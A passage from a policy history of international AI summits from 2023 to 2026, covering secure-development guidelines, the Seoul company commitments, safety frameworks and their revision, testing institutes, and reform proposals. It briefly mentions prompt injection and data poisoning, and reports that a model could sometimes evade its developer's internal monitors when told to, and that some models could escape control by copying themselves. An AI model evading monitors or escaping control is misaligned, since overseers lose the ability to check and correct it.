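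NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* deals mainly with attacks on AI, whereas the declaration was concerned with attacks that use AI. Machine-learning systems have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. In data poisoning, someone corrupts the material a model learns from. The advice covers every kind of machine-learning system and follows it through four stages:

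- **Design.** Developers work out what an attacker could gain from the system. If the AI can change files or send commands to other systems, they restrict what it may do.
- **Development.** They check where models, data and software libraries come from, and keep records so that they can restore a clean version after an attack.
- **Deployment.** They protect the model weights, watch for attempts to extract confidential information through repeated queries, and release a system only after security testing.
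- **Operation.** They monitor what goes in and what comes out, install updates automatically by default, and share what they learn from incidents.

The advice is that a company importing a model from elsewhere should treat the file as untrusted code and open it in isolation, since a malicious model file can take over the machine that loads it. Suppliers should also give customers the activity logs they need to investigate an attack, at no extra charge. Responsibility falls mainly on the supplier, because its customers usually cannot see how the model works.

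SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called the advice "a curious collection of common sense suggestions". Much of it does restate ordinary security practice, but that flaw is less serious than it sounds, since many break-ins succeed because somebody neglected such practice. A bigger weakness is that the advice was voluntary. The US Secretary of Homeland Security, Alejandro Mayorkas, described it as a "historic agreement that developers must invest" in protecting customers, but it contained only recommendations, and the agencies disclaimed liability for any harm from following them.

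The guidelines show that agencies cooperate differently from leaders. Governments use a declaration to state their intentions to each other, so diplomats look for wording that all of them can accept. The guidelines gave engineers practical instructions, which the agencies could write without settling whether AI might one day escape human control. The countries involved also differed. Czechia, Estonia, New Zealand, Norway and Poland endorsed the guidelines without having signed the declaration at Bletchley, while China, India and Brazil signed the declaration but had no agency that endorsed the guidelines. Many of the participating agencies already exchanged warnings about attacks, which takes a degree of trust that Britain did not have with China.

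Technical advice can also reach countries that were not at the summit, such as Papua New Guinea. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2024) is a translation into Tok Pisin, a language spoken there. But no security agency could have persuaded Beijing to discuss frontier AI, or obtained a model from a company that wanted to keep it private, because those tasks needed political leaders.

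### Complaints about the agenda and the guests

Before the summit, the Institute for Government doubted that "a narrowly focused and hastily organised global summit" could do much to coordinate the world's response, as The Week's *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?* reported. Some critics of the narrow focus wanted more attention to harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and false information. Others distrusted long-range prediction. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), warned that extrapolation is "a very inexact process".

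The organisers replied that other bodies were already working on bias, misinformation and job losses, and that repeating their work would waste the meeting. They planned for only about 100 participants to allow real discussion, and held four public-facing events beforehand with partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Their reply is fair on subject matter but weaker on who had a voice, because people at a preparatory workshop could not change what governments signed. Martin, who was broadly favourable, expected countries such as Nigeria, Brazil and India to demand a greater say than an apparently Anglo-American discussion had given them.

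Martin also drew a lesson from his own field, where governments had worried in good faith about a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", a single catastrophic attack that never came. They had paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws behind everyday theft and disruption. He feared that talk of human extinction could divert effort in the same way. The guidelines that followed in November partly addressed this concern for AI systems themselves, but neither they nor the declaration did anything to secure the older software that AI might soon help people attack.

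Plenty of evidence supported the charge of closeness to industry. Three company heads had suggested the summit, ten developers joined the testing statement, and Sunak finished by interviewing Elon Musk, who owned one of those developers. Gill found the conversation "oddly deferential". Martin warned of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. Large developers can afford compliance costs that would keep smaller rivals out of the market. But Martin also thought progress required partnership with the firms investing in the technology.

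In 2023 no British law gave officials access to unreleased models for testing. The government could have asked Parliament for such a law, and Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, called for binding requirements on the most powerful developers. In February 2024 the government conceded that every country would eventually want mandatory rules for powerful AI systems, but it proposed none.

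## Company promises and a network of testing institutes, Seoul 2024

Britain and South Korea jointly hosted the second AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how it would decide whether a model was too dangerous to develop or release. The British government was again announcing voluntary rules, three months after conceding that every country would eventually want binding ones.

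The first signatories included most of the leading American developers, along with Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. More had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other large Chinese developers, did not sign.

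### The eight clauses

The policy database AGORA (2024) reproduces the commitments under the same title. Most of the eight clauses leave the company some discretion.

| Clause | What the company promises | Room it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training | It decides which outside test results to consider |
| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them with examples and watch how close a model comes | It sets them itself, with advice from its home government "as appropriate" |
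| III | To explain how safeguards will keep risk within the thresholds, including protection for unreleased model weights | The clause sets no minimum standard |
| IV | To set out what it will do at a threshold, and not to develop or release a model if it cannot reduce the risk | It judges the remaining risk itself |
| V | To keep improving its tests and safeguards | The clause names no amount of money or staff |
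| VI | To give people clear responsibility for the work, and enough resources | It designs these arrangements itself |
| VII | To report publicly on all of this, and to share more with its home government | It may withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in checking it, "if at all" | It may answer that they take no part |

A threshold marks the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. A company can state a threshold as an amount of risk, such as the maximum number of percentage points by which a model may raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage. Nobody can yet measure that reliably, so companies mostly describe something a model can do, such as breaking into a well-protected network without help. The commitments allow either kind, as long as people can tell whether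 a model has crossed the threshold.

Clause IV went further than the 2023 White House promises, in which no company agreed to hold back a model. But a company that reaches a threshold may continue if it concludes that its safeguards keep the remaining risk low enough, and has to stop only if no safeguards can do that.

The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Companies could change their approach later if they told the public and gave their reasons. The commitments did not provide for an inspector or penalties.

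On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. China, which had signed the Bletchley declaration, did not join them. The statement from the Paris summit set no shared thresholds, and companies kept using their own.

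### OpenAI's threshold for hacking

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example of a threshold in practice. It covers dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it has two levels for hacking.

- A model reaches the High level if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks. It might carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities automatically. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft and have strong safeguards against misuse before release. Before using the model widely inside the company, it also needs safeguards against the model acting against its operators' intentions.
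- A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad goal alone. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards good enough for that level.

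An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require. The company's leadership can reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI's models approached these levels quickly. On one type of hacking exercise, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored the model during training and testing, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached Critical,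 and released GPT-6 Astra two days later.

OpenAI went from its first warning to a public release in 27 days. Whether it kept its promise depends on what "halt further development" means, since it described pausing only the work that fell short of its new controls. The framework allows development and release once the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI argues that the framework exists to spot such abilities early and plan for them, and that it did so here.

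In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing the model, but it still set the threshold and judged its own safeguards, and by mid-August it was rewriting the framework.

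### Who kept the promises

Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026).

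A company's safety framework can commit it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework earned 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for meeting it fully, and "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

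Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers called their standard aspirational, which partly explains the low marks. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better by adopting practices already in use. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept.

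Stelling and colleagues assessed only the text of the frameworks, so a careful company that wrote little down would score badly. Their nonprofit, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. They cite xAI as an example of how a company's practice can differ from its framework. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds, which the company left out of the final version in August 2025. The month before, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

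Other companies have revised their promises too. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. But the companies also added 173 new commitments.

Zhu then checked whether companies disclosed each change in their own accounts of the revisions. For 64% of changes, they did not say what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, they did not even mention the general subject. Companies left out weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones (70% versus 52%). OpenAI, for example, had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". It replaced this with an optional clause about outside testing and left this out of its list of 12 changes.

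AI models did much of the coding for the study, and no person besides Zhu coded the changes independently, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages. Under the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to give their reasons when they change approach but not to list what they changed. A company could therefore keep that commitment without telling readers that it had weakened a promise.

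Some revisions affected clause IV itself. For the *AI Safety Index*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Some of the companies now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Anthropic received the highest grade for its framework, a B-, while Mistral and DeepSeek failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute behind the index campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grades therefore deserve caution, but anyone can check the changes to the pause promises in the companies' own documents.

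### Whether the promises changed anything

When Anthropic loosened its promise in February 2026, it argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stop together on terms everyone can verify. The argument has some force because other companies could still develop a dangerous ability if one paused. But Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their own risk against their competitors' can all lower their standards together.

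Mistral objected to the index on different grounds. It told Axios that it publishes its model weights so that businesses can add the safety controls they need, and that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe. Mistral has not published the framework it promised, and these objections do not explain why.

The timing of the frameworks is some evidence that the Seoul commitments led some companies to publish them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, but the other nine came afterwards, several in the last days before the Paris summit. It is much less clear that having a framework made any company act differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain, noting that outsiders have done few checks and that no standard audit exists.

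*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined the separate American promises and found a similar difficulty. The six companies that scored highest, all at least 66%, were the six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Membership may have helped them comply, or companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join.

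Lawmakers later made some of the promises compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and to justify any material change within 30 days. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. The EU's Code of Practice also requires its signatories to have a framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fitted both sets of requirements.

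The Seoul commitments thus gave legislators a format they could use in law, though companies still write much of the content. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises, since they can be fined for breaking precise ones. Zhu found no sign that California's law had made revisions easier to follow. By the stricter measure, companies' accounts failed to identify 60% of changes before the law took effect and 67% afterwards, but these figures come from only eight revisions.

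### The institutes start testing together

Governments also needed their own evidence about the models. Shortly before the summit, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the early access to their models that they had reportedly agreed to at Bletchley. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the British government, when asked whether voluntary promises were enough, replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

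The leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, a general statement of cooperation on AI. In an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they agreed to coordinate their scientific work. The UK government described this as an agreement to connect the new public institutes in a network.

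The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its mission statement (2024). Its members were nearly the same as the signatories in Seoul, but Kenya joined, and Germany and Italy did not send institutes of their own, though the European Commission took part. China and India were not members.

In a joint testing exercise, several institutes run similar tests on the same models and compare results. The comparison shows how much a score depends on the tester's choices, which a government needs to know before it relies on another country's findings. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one exercise that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with help from six other members. Safeguards generally worked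 slightly less well in languages other than English. The institutes also found that when they used language models to grade the answers, people still had to check the grading.

Another exercise in 2025 moved on to AI agents. Britain led the part on hacking, and Singapore the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Methods for testing agents were so new that the institutes focused on how to run the tests rather than on ranking the models. An agent takes many steps and can fail for trivial reasons, such as a missing tool or a limit on its attempts, so it may be more dangerous than a low hacking score suggests.

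In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

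The network now works mainly on testing methods. Before the New Delhi summit of February 2026, it published the practices its members agreed on for automated tests and the questions they had not settled, as described in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Members met again in Seoul later in the year, and in July the network issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide that begins with how to define the purpose of a test and choose a suitable one. Better methods make it easier to compare models, but how much hacking ability is too much is a political question, and the ministers who promised shared thresholds in 2024 have not answered it.

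### Forecasts of AI's effect on cyber attacks

In January 2024, before the Seoul summit, Britain's NCSC forecast how AI would affect cyber attacks over the next two years. It judged that attacks would almost certainly become more numerous and do more damage. It expected AI to help most with researching targets and writing convincing fraudulent messages, and to make it easier for unskilled criminals to start carrying out attacks. The agency expected more advanced uses only from attackers with good training data, expertise and money, and thought these uses unlikely before 2025.

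Much of this proved right. The low-skilled attacker whose campaign GAO described in February 2026 fits the warning about easier entry. In November 2025, Anthropic reported what it called the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, the kind of attacker the NCSC expected to be ahead. The prediction about the number of attacks is harder to check because nobody has a reliable count of how many used AI.

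The NCSC was less accurate about where advanced abilities would come from. It expected attackers to need their own specialist data and skills, but AI companies built these abilities into general-purpose models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, three months after the forecast period ended. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits without human guidance.

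The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, assesses existing research and does not recommend policies. Staff at Britain's institute organise the work, independent researchers write the text, and a panel nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD comments on drafts. Unlike the summaries of the climate panel that inspired it, the report does not need governments to approve its wording. The writers can therefore publish findings that a government dislikes, but no government has to accept them.

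The International AI Safety Report's assessment of AI hacking changed considerably in under two years. The interim edition of May 2024 found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated attacks. The January 2025 edition judged that models could handle hacking tasks of low and medium difficulty and were improving fast. The February 2026 edition reported that AI could find vulnerabilities and write malicious code, and that criminals and state-backed groups were using it in their operations.

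As evidence, the 2026 edition cites a contest in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The figure matches DARPA's original, uncorrected count for its 2025 final. If that is the source, seven teams' systems found 77% between them, and no single agent did as well. Both full editions leave open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

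## Summits turn to investment and access, Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026

The safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due at the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, and Bengio's team had just finished the first full International AI Safety Report. France named the event the AI Action Summit and made both a small part of it.

### The Paris summit

The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called for AI that would serve everyone, under inclusive governance, while preserving national sovereignty. The summit had five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety was part of the trust theme. About 30 governments had taken part in Seoul. France invited about 90 countries and added two science days, a cultural weekend and dozens of side events, according to *What Success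 Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* (Dennis, Clifford and colleagues), published by the research organisation GovAI.

Investment drew much of the attention. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion fund for European AI. France also launched a coalition to limit AI's environmental damage. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries.

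Safety work continued on the margins of the Paris summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, that outside organisations hurriedly booked hotels around Paris for talks on security threats and company frameworks, and that discussion of the International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. He writes as a disappointed supporter of the Bletchley agenda, but these details are specific. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety and attacked countries that wanted burdensome regulation.

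The final text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence. Its signatories set out six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. A copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada includes a commitment to solutions that focus on open AI models. These models help countries that cannot afford to build their own, but also people who want to misuse them.

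The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries as signatories on the day, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The French president's office left the list open, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later reported 64 signatories. China signed, although it had not joined the ministers' statement in Seoul. France had prepared for this. Macron and Xi issued a joint declaration on AI in May 2024, and the summit's envoy, Anne Bouverot, visited Beijing that November.

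The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration. Neither gave a reason at first, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Britain cited its national interest, then said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not go far enough into "harder questions around national security". This fits the government's wider shift toward security, as it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week. Britain may also have wanted to avoid a public split with Washington, though it did not give that as a reason.

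What is known of the American reasons comes mostly from second-hand accounts. The Times reported that US negotiators had insisted on a text without references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, many people blamed the refusal partly on the statement's language about diversity and inclusion. Vance's speech suggests a broader objection to international rules that might slow American companies. The United States seems to have wanted a less demanding text, whereas Britain publicly wanted more about security. Dennis and colleagues had advised France a month earlier to put security at the centre of the agenda as the best way to keep Washington involved.

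### The New Delhi summit

India had helped run the Paris meeting and hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 20 February 2026. It admitted 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, which quotes the senior Indian official S. Krishnan describing a deliberate effort to democratise the event. About 100 people had attended the talks at Bletchley Park. Fathom's *The Biggest AI Summit Yet* counts 400 official sessions in India. The hosts also set a Guinness World Record when 250,946 students pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly.

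India organised the programme under seven *chakras*, or pillars: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, shared AI resources, and economic growth with social good. The New Delhi Declaration has the same structure. It had 88 endorsers when the summit closed, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The full text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The countries include the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

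Governments that agree on little else could sign the declaration because it required almost nothing of them. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. For most pillars, the signatories only "take note of" a new initiative, such as a charter to widen access to basic AI resources or a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another. They also promised to respect national sovereignty, and left out any mention of the United Nations, human rights and diversity. That probably made it easier for the United States to endorse this declaration after rejecting the one in Paris.

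Security has its own pillar, "Secure and Trusted AI", which is three sentences long. The signatories recognised "the importance of security in AI systems", along with "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that leave room for innovation. They also welcomed a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country could adapt. A government with few specialists might find this useful, but the declaration does not set a budget for the commons or specify what it should contain.

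The passage does not cover attackers who use AI, tests of a model's hacking ability, or incident reports. The words "risk", "safety" and "harm" do not appear anywhere in the declaration. The International AI Safety Report had described attackers who use AI that same month, so a lack of evidence cannot explain the omission. Several sessions dealt with safety and testing, but the hosts produced a text that nearly every government could accept, which meant leaving the subject out.

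The companies' pledges were modest too. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, alongside Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen. According to DT Next, the companies voluntarily promised under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments to improve understanding of how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs and other matters. They also promised to test their models in more languages and local settings.

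The second promise has some value for security, because the testing institutes had found that safeguards worked slightly less well outside English. But the companies did not add to the thresholds they had accepted in Seoul, or mention hacking. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, weeks after signing.

Investment pledges were again the main news. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the total at $200 billion, while *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (Outlook Business, 2026) reported more than $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for advanced technology companies. The two totals may cover different projects.

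The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, both used the New Delhi summit to win partners. According to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the American delegation offered technical volunteers and a programme to integrate other countries' companies with American AI products. China's delegation promoted open-source models and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

### How much each declaration gave to security

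A rough word count shows how far the emphasis moved. The Bletchley Park share below covers the passages on frontier models and their dangers, while the Seoul and New Delhi shares cover the sections that the drafters labelled as safety or security.

| Text | Space for safety and security | Example of the wording | Names cyber risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | About 45% of the words | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Yes |
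| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | About 40% | models able to "evade human oversight" | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Part of one priority out of six | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | About 12% | "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" | No |

Ministers in Seoul added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, but still wrote more about safety than about the other two subjects together. They accepted a role in promoting outside tests of dangerous models, according to the full text in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The emphasis on safety dropped sharply in Paris, where "safe" and "secure" were two adjectives in a list of seven.

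Ministers had already left cyber risk out at the Seoul summit, where they named two kinds of severe danger: models that help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human control, for instance by copying themselves without permission. The Bletchley text had named cyber risk alongside biotechnology six months earlier. Companies still covered cyber risk in their own safety frameworks.

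The meaning of "security" also changed. At Bletchley Park, governments worried about the damage a powerful model might do to other people's computers. In New Delhi, they mostly meant that AI products should themselves be secure and trustworthy. A bank needs both kinds of protection, since a secure AI product does little to stop a criminal with a capable model.

However, a passage's length is a poor measure of its effect, because the Bletchley Declaration was no more binding than the New Delhi declaration.

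### Had the series abandoned its purpose?

After the Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had "excised" discussions of risk, and that the summit series might no longer serve the purpose its founders intended. The organisers had taken up topics that the UN and the OECD already covered.

*The AI Summit Series*, a GovAI essay by Velasco from before the Paris meeting, makes a related complaint about attention. It argues that senior officials and executives already face half a dozen large AI events a year, cannot work seriously on five subjects at one summit, and will stop coming if it resembles the others. A changing agenda also makes it hard for one host to build on the last host's results. The shared risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose before Paris are one example of unfinished work.

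Supporters of the wider agenda worried instead that a few rich countries and companies were making decisions about a technology that would affect everyone. Only ten countries, all of them wealthy, had signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. Global Solutions Initiative's *Shaping a Pro-Human AI Future* insists that a "narrow set of countries or companies" cannot dictate AI's course. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of building a view of AI governance led by the Global South, meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

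The immediate difficulty for many of these governments was getting enough computing power, skilled people and reliable connections to use AI at all. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes an online workshop in May 2026 at which African participants asked how poorer economies could get computing power in practice. They also objected to companies training models on African data without the consent of the communities it came from. Latin American participants wanted companies to check their effects on human rights. Several groups asked the organisers to treat surveillance and the energy and water use of data centres as AI risks, alongside the dangers of future models.

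Opening the New Delhi summit to a large crowd did not necessarily give civil society groups and academics more influence, and governments and companies still controlled the texts. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) found in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that these groups still had little meaningful part in the summit series. A second Brookings article, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, asked future hosts to include them in planning the agenda instead of giving them last-day slots in out-of-the-way rooms.

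Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, attended all four summits and defends them as slow but real progress. In the interview *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, he points to the network of testing institutes, a new UN scientific panel and the fact that leading developers take testing seriously. He compares the process with the eradication of smallpox and with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, both of which looked untidy while under way.

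The treaty is an awkward example to use in support of a broad agenda, because Velasco and colleagues attribute its success partly to its clearly defined scope. It also bound the countries that joined. The testing institutes, which are Cuéllar's best evidence, came out of the two earlier summits, which had narrower programmes.

The critics are right that Paris and New Delhi did little about dangerous models, but their opponents are also right that most states have more urgent needs and that a small group's rules may carry little weight elsewhere. The two sides' aims overlap in cybersecurity. A country without computing power, trained staff or access to a capable model cannot easily search its hospitals' software for flaws, and attackers can use its unpatched machines against others. The New Delhi charter on AI resources could have covered access for defence, but the signatories described it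 only in terms of innovation and development.

### The reform proposals

Researchers had proposed ways to repair the summit series before these two summits. The most complete plan came in January 2025 from a University of Oxford group led by Lucia Velasco, which drew on a workshop with past organisers. GovAI published similar ideas the same winter. The two sets of advice are not fully independent, because four of the five people who wrote GovAI's advice for Paris also contributed to the Oxford work.

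#### A separate safety track

The Oxford group wanted each summit to have two tracks. The first would cover only the governance of the most capable AI, and the second would let a much larger group discuss public benefits. The first track's proposed core members were 15 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates, with leading AI companies as possible observers. The core members would set the safety agenda together, while the host would keep control of the wider programme.

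This would have kept safety on the agenda when the host changed and left the summit open to everyone else. But more than 170 UN members would have had no vote on the rules for the strongest models. The group suggested published membership criteria with regular reviews, but countries with little AI industry would still have struggled to qualify.

Ó hÉigeartaigh preferred to move safety out of the summits. He expected a meeting that combined extreme risks, growth and inclusion to produce weak compromises on all three. He suggested that Britain and the United States could begin with joint testing, bring in other allies, and rely on a country such as Singapore to build links with China. He thought governments that agreed on little else might still cooperate to keep powerful models away from criminals, because large states have many computers to defend.

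No host has adopted the two-track plan. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, lists two priorities for the next meeting, prosperity and trustworthy use, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Six governments and ten companies made new promises on AI security in November 2026 through a separate document, the Paris Call.

#### A small permanent staff

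Each host has built its own team, so experience and records can be lost when the summit moves to a new host. The Oxford group considered three remedies: light cooperation between hosts, a small core staff that stays for several summits, and a fully independent secretariat. It recommended the core staff, with past, present and future hosts coordinating their plans. A larger organisation might last longer, but the group feared it would make hosting less attractive to presidents and prime ministers, whose personal interest had helped win commitments.

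Eighteen months later, in a July 2026 follow-up, Velasco and colleagues found that the series still had only an ad hoc secretariat. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* (2026), the nonprofit Partnership on AI offers to do some of the work by tracking what governments and companies promised at each summit. It can publish the results but cannot hold governments accountable for missed deadlines. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that the New Delhi Declaration also has no means of enforcement or accountability.

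#### A fixed schedule

The Oxford group proposed yearly summits, with smaller meetings of ministers and technical experts in between to check progress. Dennis and colleagues thought a gap of six to nine months might better suit the speed of AI development, though they doubted that heads of government could meet so often. The gaps have instead grown longer. The Seoul summit came less than seven months after Bletchley Park, Paris about nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. The Geneva summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027, will come 16 months after New Delhi.

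Governments took up the idea of naming hosts well in advance. At New Delhi, the United Arab Emirates announced that it would co-host the Geneva meeting with Switzerland and hold its own summit in 2028 (Al Jundi, 2026). This gives organisers the two years' notice that the Oxford group wanted. Governments have not adopted the group's method of choosing hosts, in which core members would bid and vote within a regional rotation, and Switzerland was not on the group's suggested list of core members.

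#### Links to the United Nations

Both groups of researchers wanted the summits to share information and coordinate agendas with the UN, so that a small, fast forum could work on frontier models while the UN gave every country a voice. The UN has since created its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in July 2026. United Nations (2026) describes a joint secretariat drawn from four UN bodies and an independent 40-member scientific panel co-chaired by Bengio. The secretariat gives the UN forum permanent staff, which the summits lack.

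Cooperation between the summits and the UN remains informal. Swiss officials told the May workshop that they wanted to avoid duplicating the UN's work, and planned to introduce their summit at another UN-linked event in Geneva that July. The next Global Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit, so many of the same officials will have to prepare for both.

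## From safety institutes to security institutes, January 2025 to March 2026

While the summit declarations gave less space to security, Britain and the United States were reorganising their testing institutes around it. Both dropped "safety" from their institute's name in the first half of 2025. The institutes were to keep testing frontier models for hacking ability but examine fewer other dangers. In the United States, developers also no longer had to report anything to the federal government.

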